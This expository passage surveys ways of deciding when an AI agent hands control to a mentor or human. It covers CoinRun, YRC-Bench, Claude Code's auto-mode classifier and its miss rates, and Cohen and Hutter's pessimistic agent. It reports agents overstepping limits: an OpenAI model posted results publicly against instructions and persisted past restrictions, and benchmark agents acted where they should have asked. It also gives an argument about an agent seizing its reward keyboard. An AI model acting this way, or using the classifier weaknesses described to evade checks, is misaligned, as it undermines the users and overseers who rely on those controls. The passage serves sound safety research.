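To test how much information the features contain, Trinh and colleagues trained two further rules directly on the levels with moved coins, with the mentor available. Each rule selected whether the agent or the mentor acted at each step, and learned from the reward. One rule received the raw image and the other the agent's internal features. A designer could not normally train a rule this way, because it requires access to the new environment, but the results give an estimate of how well a trigger could perform. The table shows how often each rule handed control to the mentor.

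| Input to the rule | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% |

The first rule had clearly learned to call the mentor when there was a coin, but the second called less often then. When Trinh and colleagues watched the second rule's runs, they found that it tended to call near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. Many of the moved coins were on ledges, so calling there was a good strategy for a rule that could not detect coins. Both rules did far better than any of the practical triggers, and even better than the mentor playing alone.

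The evidence falls slightly short of Trinh and colleagues' conclusion that the agent's features do not capture the coin at all. The features might contain a faint trace of the coin that a rule trained for reward fails to use, especially when ledges work so well. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to predict from the features whether a coin is on the screen, but the study does not report one. Results from the 2021 study also cast doubt on the conclusion. That study used the rate at which agents touched an invisible coin to estimate how often an agent that completely ignored the coin would collect it. Even agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed the moved coin less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin must have had some effect on their behavior, and their networks had not discarded it entirely.

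A faint trace is still unlikely to set off an ordinary trigger. Entropy and distance scores combine everything the network represents into one number, so larger changes caused by ledges and monsters can easily mask a small change caused by the coin.

### Why the raw image was not enough

Deep SVDD on the raw image barely improved on the output triggers and did worse than Deep SVDD on the internal features. The image does contain the coin, as the 11.4% and 0% in the table show. This suggests that discarded features were not the only problem, because otherwise a trigger that used the raw image should have solved it.

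Trinh and colleagues note that the coin takes up far fewer pixels than the background, the ground and the monsters. In a 64 by 64 pixel image, for example, a 5 by 5 pixel coin would cover 0.6% of the area. Deep SVDD compares features computed by its own network rather than raw pixels, but those features may also omit the coin. The network is trained to map all familiar images close to one point, and this training doesn't reward it for preserving information about a small yellow object. The successful rule received the same image, but it had learned from reward in the new levels that the coin mattered.

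The trigger is therefore hard to fix by making it more sensitive. A lower threshold would catch more misplaced coins, but probably also more new backgrounds and unfamiliar monsters that don't change what the agent should do. The study did not measure false alarms from harmless visual changes. Researchers could measure them by changing the background while leaving the coin at the wall, where the agent still does the right thing, and counting the requests for help. Without such a test, nobody knows how many false alarms would come with an image trigger sensitive enough to detect misplaced coins reliably.

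### A benchmark for giving up and taking back control

One game and one pair of agents are a narrow basis for conclusions about triggers in general. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, YRC-Bench, for the problem they call "learning to yield and request control" (*Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, 2025). At each step, a rule determines whether the agent or an expert acts, including when the agent takes back control. The designer can use the agent and its training tasks to build the rule, but not the expert or the new tasks. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh and colleagues, 2025), the published version, calls this setting YRC-0. The results below come from the first version, which covers 19 environments.

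| Suite | Environments | Training tasks | New tasks | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 3 grid puzzles | Smaller grids | Larger grids | PPO agent trained on the new tasks |
| Procgen | 11 video games | Easy levels | Hard levels | PPO agent trained on the new tasks |
| CLIPort | 5 robot-arm tasks | Familiar shapes and colours | New shapes and colours | Hand-written program |

CoinRun is one of the 11 games, but the benchmark makes its levels harder without moving the coin. The benchmark therefore mainly tests agents that lack the necessary skills, and is less informative about agents that pursue the wrong goal.

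The score subtracts a cost for each step on which the expert acts:

$$r_t=R(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\bar{R}$$

Here *R* is the ordinary reward and the barred *R* is the expert's average reward per step on the new tasks. The factor α, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for help. If the expert earns 10 points in an average episode of 100 steps, its average is 0.1 per step. With α at 0.5, the agent loses 0.05 for each step of help, so asking on 20 steps lowers its score by 1 point. With α at 1, an agent that lets the expert take every step scores about 0. Danesh and colleagues combine the results for six values of α into a single number.

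As in Da Silva and colleagues' study, reward does not separate catastrophes from ordinary failures. In CoinRun, dying in lava and running out of time both give zero reward, so a handover rule can score well by requesting help less often, even if the agent sometimes dies as a result. The benchmark does not report how often rules miss dangerous steps.

### The gap to an ideal rule

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods. In some, the agent always asked the expert for help, never asked, or asked at random, with a probability of either one half or a tuned value. The others based the decision on the agent's confidence, measured from its logits or probabilities, or on Deep SVDD applied to various combinations of the image, the agent's internal features and its action probabilities. They again used an "oracle", trained with PPO on the new tasks with the expert present, to estimate what an ideal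 rule could achieve.

No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and random asking with a tuned probability beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Random asking may have done well partly because the score deducts the same amount for an expert step whether it is part of a long takeover or a single interruption. With random requests on 10% of steps, control switches between the agent and the expert on about 18% of steps, which would be exhausting for a human overseer. duo-ai's *Problem setting*, the documentation of a software package for the same problem, adds a separate penalty for each switch.

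The gap to the oracle was widest in the robot-arm tasks. In one of them, packing pairs of objects into boxes, the weakest version of the oracle scored 0.83 and the best practical method 0.73. In the other four, the oracle's minimum lead ranged from 21% to 40%. Practical methods came close to the oracle in only three environments, including LavaGap, where the agent has to cross a grid with deadly lava. The LavaGap result is only somewhat encouraging, because the agent had already encountered lava in training and the new tasks differed only in having a larger grid.

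In 15 of the 19 environments, oracles that received the raw observation did better than those that received only the agent's internal features or action probabilities, which suggests that agents often discard useful information. Danesh and colleagues take this result to mean that an agent trained only to act alone does not develop useful, easily accessible information about its own uncertainty. The difference was small in MiniGrid, where the observations are simple symbols and the features retain most of the relevant information.

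Without access to the new tasks, however, the raw observation was much less useful. Methods based on the agent's confidence significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. This result may understate what novelty detection can do, because Danesh and colleagues used Deep SVDD's default settings without tuning. They also describe the rule inconsistently. In the main text, the agent yields control in states far from the training data, but in the appendix, it yields when the anomaly score is below the threshold, which would mean asking for help in the most familiar states.

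### Choosing a threshold in advance

The best threshold depends on how the agent will perform in the new environment, which the designer cannot observe. Danesh and colleagues therefore choose a threshold by simulating the handover on the training tasks. They make a weaker version of the agent, for example by training it half as much, and use the fully trained agent as the expert. They then try thresholds at every tenth percentile of the weaker agent's scores and keep the one that gives the best result.

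This worked well in the reported environments. Choosing the threshold with access to the real test conditions improved results little, except in CoinRun and the game Bossfight. Replacing the simple threshold rules with rules the oracle had learned improved results greatly in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that the simple rules are the main limitation, since a single cut-off on a single score cannot express a good strategy for deciding when to ask for help.

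The choice of environments favours this result. The weakened agent had to score at most five times what the real agent scored on the new tasks, and at most half of what the real agent scored in training. Danesh and colleagues excluded environments where they could not meet these conditions, and report that the rehearsal worked poorly in many of those excluded. Checking the first condition requires knowing how well the agent does on the new tasks. A designer may have a rough idea of this for a robot moving to a similar building, but not for a danger nobody has thought of.

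This kind of rehearsal is even less suited to goal misgeneralization. The weakened agent fails because it lacks skill, and a threshold that works for it will tend to respond to hesitation. The CoinRun agent was skilled, and the rehearsal would use levels where the coin is still at the wall, so the mistake the trigger is meant to catch would never occur.

In theoretical work, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can learn safely and effectively if it can ask a mentor and transfer what it learns between similar states. This relies on an assumption stated in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025), that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. For a deep network, whether this holds depends largely on how the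 designer measures similarity. The CoinRun agent's internal features may be almost the same for a level with a coin in the middle as for one without, even though the right action is different.

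## Action blockers and requests for approval in language-model agents

The CoinRun agent could only run and jump, but agents built on large language models can run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages and buy things. Developers use reinforcement learning to train them to take many such actions in sequence. Two kinds of trigger now limit what these agents do alone. A classifier can check each proposed action, as the 2017 blocker did in Atari games, or the agent can stop and ask the user. Many of the published figures come from the companies that sell the agents.

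### Users who approve almost everything

The simplest safeguard is to make the user approve every action that could change something. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did this by default on its individual and team plans until August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the requests altogether.

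Anthropic tested people's attention to approval requests with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people, but it is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests stop reading them. The testers may also have been less careful than they would be with their own projects.

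### A classifier in place of the user

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's alternative, in which the agent can read files and edit those inside the user's project without a check. Most other actions go to a second language model, which acts as the blocker. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage, which reasons before answering, re-examines any action the first one flagged.

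The 2017 blocker learned from labelled examples, while Anthropic's classifier follows written instructions, including more than twenty default rules against actions such as irreversible deletion. A written rule can cover an action that nobody has recorded, which helps against novel catastrophes. However, Anthropic tuned the classifier on mistakes it had already seen, mainly cases where agents did more than the user wanted or misjudged how much an action would affect.

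When an action is blocked, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. The user normally takes over only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so a single false alarm causes little disruption. Actions that the classifier misses do not count toward either limit. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that in unattended scheduled runs, the handover request waits until someone opens the session.

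### Published miss and false-alarm rates

Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | 52 | 6.6% misses | 17% misses |
| Synthetic attempts to send private data outside | 1,000 | 1.8% misses | 5.7% misses |

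The second stage removes about 19 of every 20 false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for real use, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Those cases include only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic advises against using auto mode to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

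The classifier did well compared with the testers, blocking 937 of the same 1,053 commands, a miss rate of 11%. The testers rejected 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. These results are weak evidence of how a person would do with only a few difficult cases each day, because the testers were answering a stream of routine requests.

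Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran an independent test with harder cases. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs. The user's aim was clear, but the exact targets often were not. There were similar items nearby that the user had not authorised the agent to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

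| Actions counted | Unsafe actions | Miss rate | Safe actions | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 142 | 81.0% | 111 | 19.8% |
| Only those the classifier checked | 91 | 70.3% | 69 | 31.9% |

The two rows differ because auto mode exempts some types of action from the check. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their results with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Most of the misses Anthropic found also involved questions of permission. Still, deleting or cancelling the wrong thing is a familiar danger, and a user who relied on the 17% would have been badly wrong about these tasks. A language model labelled the actions, and a human checker agreed with 44 of 50 labels.

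Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Anthropic never had access to some of these attacks, so the improvement extended to new attacks, though not necessarily to new kinds of danger.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. A language model graded the sessions. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so people with riskier projects may have preferred manual approval. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

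Another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material the agent reads. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode, so the classifier could add little protection. OpenAI's agent Codex has a similar check, Auto-review, which reduced the success rate of attacks on one OpenAI model from 19.03% to 5.83%. Willison (2026), an independent commentator, asked for more outside confirmation of Anthropic's results. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) notes that neither company has released an open benchmark for its check.

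### When the agent stops to ask

An agent that detects its own uncertainty could ask the user for help before a classifier has to intervene. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on harder tasks, but the increase was smaller.

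Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of the agent's turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving its actions in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving every action to watching and stepping in, which is the human-gated scheme of the early teaching experiments.

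Of the agent's stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments, but the study does not report how often it failed to stop when it should have.

The same study looked at agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic found that it tended to overestimate human involvement.

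### Knowing better than acting

Benchmarks can count how often an agent fails to stop when it should, because their designers decide in advance when it should ask. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action. Three computer science students labelled whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The models chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would have held back (misses), and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most would have acted (false alarms). Both rates are measured against the students' opinions, which were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios.

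The models chose to act less often, by between 17 and 63 percentage points, when an action could not be undone, such as deleting a file permanently instead of moving it to the trash. But in a second test, the models carried out tasks with simulated tools, and every model asked for approval less often than when it had only judged a proposed action. One model's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Some of the drop could be harmless, because the models chose their own actions in this test and may have chosen milder ones. Three of the models followed explicit written rules almost perfectly, so Pochampally attributes the gap to ambiguous permission rather than a general inability to follow rules.

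*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should complete one and decline or ask about the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses would get no pair right. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents stopped too late. One cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory, which left the traveller without a seat. The agent reported the problem when it could no longer be prevented, like the robot that calls for a reset after getting stuck.

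*SEAM* (2026) shows that agents can recognize a reason to stop and still go ahead. It tested agents that operate websites, using tasks with a hidden conflict, such as booking an MRI scan for a patient with a pacemaker. When asked directly whether they should stop, models that reasoned before answering said yes on 90–97% of the harmful tasks and on only 9–15% of similar harmless ones. Yet they still confirmed harmful actions during the tasks. In about half to nearly nine-tenths of the harmful runs, depending on the model, the agent had written the conflict down. Asking this question during the task reduced harmful confirmations by only 11.5 percentage points in models that reasoned first and 5.3 in those that did not.

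These models failed even though they had the relevant fact and could draw the right conclusion from it, whereas the CoinRun agent's network may barely have registered the coin. The question helped more when the fact was on the current page than when the agent had read it several screens earlier. A trigger that consults the model at the last step can therefore miss a danger that the model recognises when given all the facts together.

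### Whether uncertainty predicts harm

Several systems use an uncertainty score as the trigger. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model proposes each action, and a larger model takes over when the proposal's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The controller in *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) chooses whether to act, gather information or call a human. It learned from simulated outcomes of each choice, including irreversible errors, and raised an agent's overall benchmark score by up to 0.0575. According to *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), researchers evaluate uncertainty-triggered methods for agents by how much the whole pipeline's performance improves. This improvement doesn't show how often the trigger failed to activate before a harmful action.

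In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in a run. These experiments measured task success, not harm.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) tested for harm more directly. It trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input, to grade the risk of the model's next tool call as low, medium or high. For one model, the probe graded 90.3% of calls correctly, but grading every call "low" would have been correct for 88.8%. The probe graded 17 of the 69 high-risk calls as low and 3 as medium, a miss rate of 29%. For a second model, it missed 28 of 89 high-risk calls, or 31%. The test calls came from the same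 dataset as the training calls, so the miss rate could well be higher for unfamiliar tools.

An agent can also receive explicit permission to give up. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested 12 models on 144 high-stakes scenarios and found that instructions to quit when necessary substantially improved safety. Adding such instructions takes little effort, but *SEAM*'s results suggest that they will not always help, even when the agent has enough information to stop.

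### Monitoring a whole run

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it published results on a public website after its user had told it to post them only in an internal channel. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such behaviour, and checks on individual actions were not enough, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something the user would not have approved.

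OpenAI built new tests from these incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the run and lets it continue if the alarm was false. This is closer to a handover than auto mode is, since a blocked agent in auto mode normally continues without the user.

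OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, all drawn from failures it had already discovered. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before and that every miss was of low severity, but it gives neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate. OpenAI rated the severity itself, and one of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine if the command had not timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks before its July post.

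## The pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor

None of the triggers described so far comes with a guarantee about dangers nobody has thought of. For an idealized agent, Cohen and Hutter proved a guarantee that covers even catastrophes the designer can't describe. They set aside whether any computer could run such an agent.

### Assuming the worst among plausible worlds

The agent begins with a list of world-models. Each one gives the probability of every possible next observation and reward, given the agent's next action and everything that has happened so far. The list can be infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered. Most earlier work on worst-case planning assumed a fixed set of states and approximate knowledge of what each action does in each of them. Cohen and Hutter point out that an agent can get this knowledge only by visiting the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

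Every model ν has a starting weight *w*(ν), and the weights add up to 1. As evidence arrives, the agent updates them with Bayes' rule:

$$w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\propto w(\nu)\prod_{k<t}\nu(o_k,r_k\mid h_{<k},a_k)$$

Here *h* is the history, and *a*, *o* and *r* are the action, observation and reward at each step. Models that gave a high probability to what happened gain weight, and the others lose weight. The updated weights are called the posterior.

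The agent then goes down the list, starting with the heaviest model, until the total weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. For each policy π, it calculates the expected discounted reward *V* under every model in this set, on a scale from 0 to 1, and keeps the lowest value. It picks the policy whose lowest value is highest:

$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^\beta}V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

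The delivery robot from the earlier example faces a dark rectangle on the floor of a new building. It can roll across, which it has never tried here, or take a detour it knows is safe. Suppose it has three world-models.

| What the rectangle is | Posterior weight | Value of crossing | Value of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doormat | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A wet patch that slows the wheels | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
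| A staircase leading down | 0.03 | 0 | 0.6 |

An ordinary agent that averages over the models would value crossing at about 0.86 and roll forward. At β = 0.95, the pessimistic robot may do the same. The doormat and wet-patch models have a combined weight of 0.97, which exceeds β, so the robot leaves out the staircase model and crossing has a worst-case value of 0.7. At β = 0.98, their combined weight is slightly too low, so the robot has to include the staircase model. Crossing then has a worst-case value of 0, and the robot does not cross.

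This protection works only if the staircase model is on the list and has enough weight. If designers replace the posterior with an ensemble of five networks, and all five model the rectangle as a doormat, taking the worst case over them gives no protection.

### When the agent defers

The agent also keeps a weighted list of mentor-models, which are hypotheses about the mentor's policy. It updates their weights only on steps where the mentor acted. At every step, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates *X*, the value of following that mentor-model in that world. It compares *X* with *Y*, the worst-case value of its own best policy, and defers to the mentor if

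$$X>Y+Z\qquad\text{or}\qquad Y=0$$

where *Z* is a positive random number drawn afresh each time. Cohen and Hutter call *Y* = 0 the "zero condition".

With β at 0.98, the robot's *Y* is 0.6. Suppose it considers the mentor equally likely to cross or take the detour, and *Z* is spread evenly between 0 and 2. If it draws the doormat model and a mentor who crosses, *X* is 0.9, and *Z* is small enough to trigger a request 15% of the time. Across all draws, the robot has about a 7% chance of deferring at each step. It no longer has a reason to ask if the mentor crosses safely, because the staircase model loses its weight, or if the mentor keeps taking the detour, because the robot learns that the mentor does not cross. If the detour were closed and every remaining plan had a worst-case value of 0, the robot would defer with certainty.

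Unlike an uncertainty threshold, this rule accounts for the stakes. The world-models may make different predictions about a patterned carpet, but if they all assign a value of at least 0.8 to crossing it, the robot has little to gain from asking the mentor.

### Doing at least as well as the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually stays above the mentor's value minus any margin, however small. They also prove that the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero.

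In outline, the argument assumes that the true environment is on the list. Any model that keeps its weight for ever must then become accurate about the actions the agent takes, since otherwise the evidence would reduce its weight. For those actions, the worst case over the set approaches the true value. Suppose that the mentor's policy remained clearly better than the agent's. The agent would keep asking with a probability that does not shrink to zero, so it would keep seeing the results of the mentor's behaviour, and the models in the set would become accurate about those too. Because the agent always picks the policy with the best worst case, it could not go on choosing a worse one. Once the mentor offers no clear advantage, *X* rarely exceeds *Y* by more than the random margin *Z*, and the requests become rare.

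These results are weaker than they may sound. The performance result compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position, so it does not by itself rule out catastrophes. A robot lying at the bottom of the stairs only has to match a mentor controlling it from there. The number of requests to the mentor can also be unlimited even if the probability of asking goes to zero. If the probability at step *t* were 1/*t*, for example, the expected number of requests would keep growing, reaching about 14 after a million steps. In a comment on Cohen's post introducing the paper (2020), Rohin Shah summarised the agent as asking the mentor finitely many times, but the proof does not establish this.

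### Avoiding an event that has never happened

The safety theorem concerns an event *E*, which can be any condition on the history and the next action, such as "the robot rolls off the top step". For an agent running for ever,

$$P(\text{the agent is the first to cause }E)\le\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where μ is the true environment and *w*(μ) is its starting weight. To explain *c*<sub>E</sub>, Cohen and Hutter imagine a second model, μ<sub>E</sub>, which is identical to the truth until *E* happens and predicts a reward of zero for ever afterwards. The constant *c*<sub>E</sub> is the starting weight of μ<sub>E</sub> divided by that of μ.

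Until *E* happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can separate them and μ<sub>E</sub> keeps *c*<sub>E</sub> times the weight of the true model. The models the agent leaves out have a combined weight of less than 1 − β, so the agent must include μ<sub>E</sub> if its weight exceeds 1 − β. Any policy that causes *E* at the next step then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent prefers any policy with a positive worst-case value, and if there is none, the zero condition applies and the mentor chooses, so the agent itself never takes the action that causes *E*.

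This reasoning fails only if the weight of the truth drops so far that μ<sub>E</sub> leaves the set. Misleading observations could cause that, but it is unlikely because 1/*w*(μ | *h*) behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, where the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 100 is at most 1 in 100. The weight of the truth therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value.

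The required β can be extreme. Suppose *w*(μ) is 10⁻⁶, *c*<sub>E</sub> is 10⁻³ and the designer accepts a 1% risk. Then

$$1-\beta=0.01\times10^{-3}\times10^{-6}=10^{-11}$$

so β has to be 0.99999999999. With β at 0.95, the formula gives a limit of 50 million, which tells the designer nothing about a probability. The agent might still be safe at 0.95, but the theorem would not show it.

Even these inputs are generous, because under a common prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program, a *c*<sub>E</sub> of 10⁻³ leaves about 10 bits to describe the event, and a *w*(μ) of 10⁻⁶ leaves about 20 bits to describe the whole world. Cohen and Hutter reply that *w*(μ) is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because the mentor can act alone for a long initial period and the agent can use the resulting posterior as its new prior. If this raised *w*(μ) to 0.5, a 1 − β of 5 × 10⁻⁶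 would be enough. But more data can't raise *c*<sub>E</sub> in the same way, because the two models make the same predictions until the event occurs.

The designer therefore still needs to know something about the dangers. For each event the theorem is to cover, the models must include a version of the truth that predicts zero reward after that event. Cohen and Hutter meet this requirement by including every model that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory. The theorem then covers every event that a program can detect within related limits. In his post, Cohen writes that the designer only needs an upper limit on how hard the bad outcome is to compute. He adds that a more complicated event requires a higher β for the same protection.

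### Who takes the last step

The theorem limits actions that immediately cause the event. For example, when a robot releases its brake at the top of a ramp, it has not yet hit the person at the bottom. Cohen notes that "the agent takes an action that will probably cause *E* later" is an event too, so the theorem can cover it. But detecting that event may take much more computation, which could put it outside the limits the designer has set.

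In one example from the paper, a mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will pick heads more than half the time in the long run, however high β is. An observer keeping count will therefore eventually be 99% certain that the coin is biased, which would have been unlikely if the mentor had made every choice. But the observer reaching that certainty is an unprecedented event, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the one to cause it. Both results can hold only if the agent's choices bring the count close to the threshold and an ordinary flip by the mentor usually takes it over.

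The same could happen with a real danger. An agent might hand over control in a position that the mentor would never have entered and that leaves no safe move. The resulting accident would not violate the theorem, because the mentor took the last action.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the mentor's own mistakes. A new agent with a high β may defer often, so a clumsy mentor could cause the catastrophe long before the agent learns to act alone. The event would then no longer be unprecedented, so the guarantee would no longer apply to it. If a mentor lets the robot roll down the stairs, the theorem gives no assurance that the robot won't do it again, although the robot may have learned that falling is bad.

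The theorem also applies equally to good and bad events. Using the lift in the east wing for the first time is a simple unprecedented event, so a very pessimistic robot will avoid it or wait for the mentor to do it. The agent's low miss rate therefore comes with false alarms on harmless new events. Cohen says it isn't clear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust, and that it might never do much better than a human. In the same discussion, Shah doubted that any method that ignores what people value could rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other techniques.

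### Acting safely and recognising danger

The theorem requires less of a human mentor than blocking requires of a human overseer, because the mentor only has to behave safely when in control. As Cohen and Hutter point out, people are unlikely to stumble on a complicated sequence of actions that ends in disaster, even if they would not recognise it as dangerous.

Suppose the delivery robot learns to save time by leaving parcels in a corridor, and over a week the pile blocks a fire exit. An overseer who approves one parcel at a time may see nothing wrong with any single delivery. A mentor who delivers parcels by hand carries each one to its door, so the exit stays clear even if the mentor has never thought about fire safety. The agent that died for points in Road Runner is a similar case.

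As a corollary, Cohen and Hutter show that the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to zero as β approaches 1, provided that a program within the set limits can identify such actions. The mentor doesn't have to explain or even know why those actions are bad. But the mentor's ordinary habits are safe mainly in ordinary situations, so a mentor who is called only when the agent is in trouble may have to recognise the danger.

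### Two explanations for the same reward

Pessimism could also help with the wrong goals that the CoinRun agents learned. Suppose an agent has two plausible models, one in which the coin gives the reward and one in which the wall does. A pessimistic agent would collect the coin before going on to the wall, because that is good under both models, while running past the coin is worthless under the first. This works only if the agent's models represent the coin, and the CoinRun agent's network may barely have represented it.

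Cohen and Hutter make an informal argument of this kind about an advanced agent that human operators reward through a keyboard. One model predicts reward when the operators are satisfied, and another when certain keys are pressed, whoever presses them. An agent that relies on the keyboard model has a reason to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that includes both models expects little reward from seizing it, because the operators would not be satisfied. Cohen thinks this takes a much lower β than the theorem requires for a guarantee against a catastrophe that kills everyone. Cohen and Hutter present the argument as motivation and have not proved it.

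### Truth, computing power and time

These results all assume that the true environment is on the agent's list. If it isn't, *w*(μ) is zero and the limit on the risk becomes infinite. The assumption is easy to accept if the list contains all computable models, but no computer can work through such a list. A list short enough to be practical will almost certainly leave out the real world. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is tractable only with a very simple set of models.

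Planning is also a problem, because the algorithm that closely approximates the agent goes through every possible future up to a fixed horizon. With γ at 0.99 and a tolerated error of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. With four actions and four combinations of observation and reward, each step has 16 possible outcomes, so the algorithm has to evaluate 16⁴⁵⁹ futures, more than 10⁵⁵⁰.

The limit on risk applies from the first step, but the performance results do not show how many requests the agent will make in its first year or when it will match the mentor. Cohen and Hutter explain that a limit on regret is impossible in fully general environments, because some contain traps that no agent could foresee. Plaut and colleagues later obtained guarantees of a different kind by assuming that the agent can transfer knowledge between similar inputs.

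The performance results also require every real reward to be above some small positive number, so that the zero condition occurs only finitely often. Cohen notes that violating this requirement would undermine the performance results but not the safety theorem.

### Learning which actions a mentor avoids

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) had already proved finite limits for a narrower problem. It starts with a simple example of a trap. In one world, action *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action *b* leads to a state with no reward and no way out. In another world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't be guaranteed to do well in both. If it can ask a mentor who never enters traps, a single answer tells it which action is safe.

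Kosoy requires a mentor who never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and who takes a best action with probability above some minimum ε in every state. The agent has *N* hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the mentor's policy. At regular intervals it picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it has not ruled out. If any of them predicts that the mentor would never take this action in the current state, the agent delegates the step to the mentor.

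The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, so that a remote possibility of danger does not hold it back for ever. η plays the same role as β. If the staircase hypothesis has a probability of 0.03, the agent discards it when η is 0.05 but keeps it when η is 0.01. The chance of ever discarding the true hypothesis is at most η(*N* − 1).

The proof limits the number of requests by counting information. The agent asks only when hypotheses with real weight disagree about what the mentor would do, so the answer is informative on average. The initial uncertainty over *N* equally likely hypotheses is ln *N*, and each request removes an amount of at least the order of ηε. The expected number of requests is therefore at most of the order of

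$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\epsilon}$$

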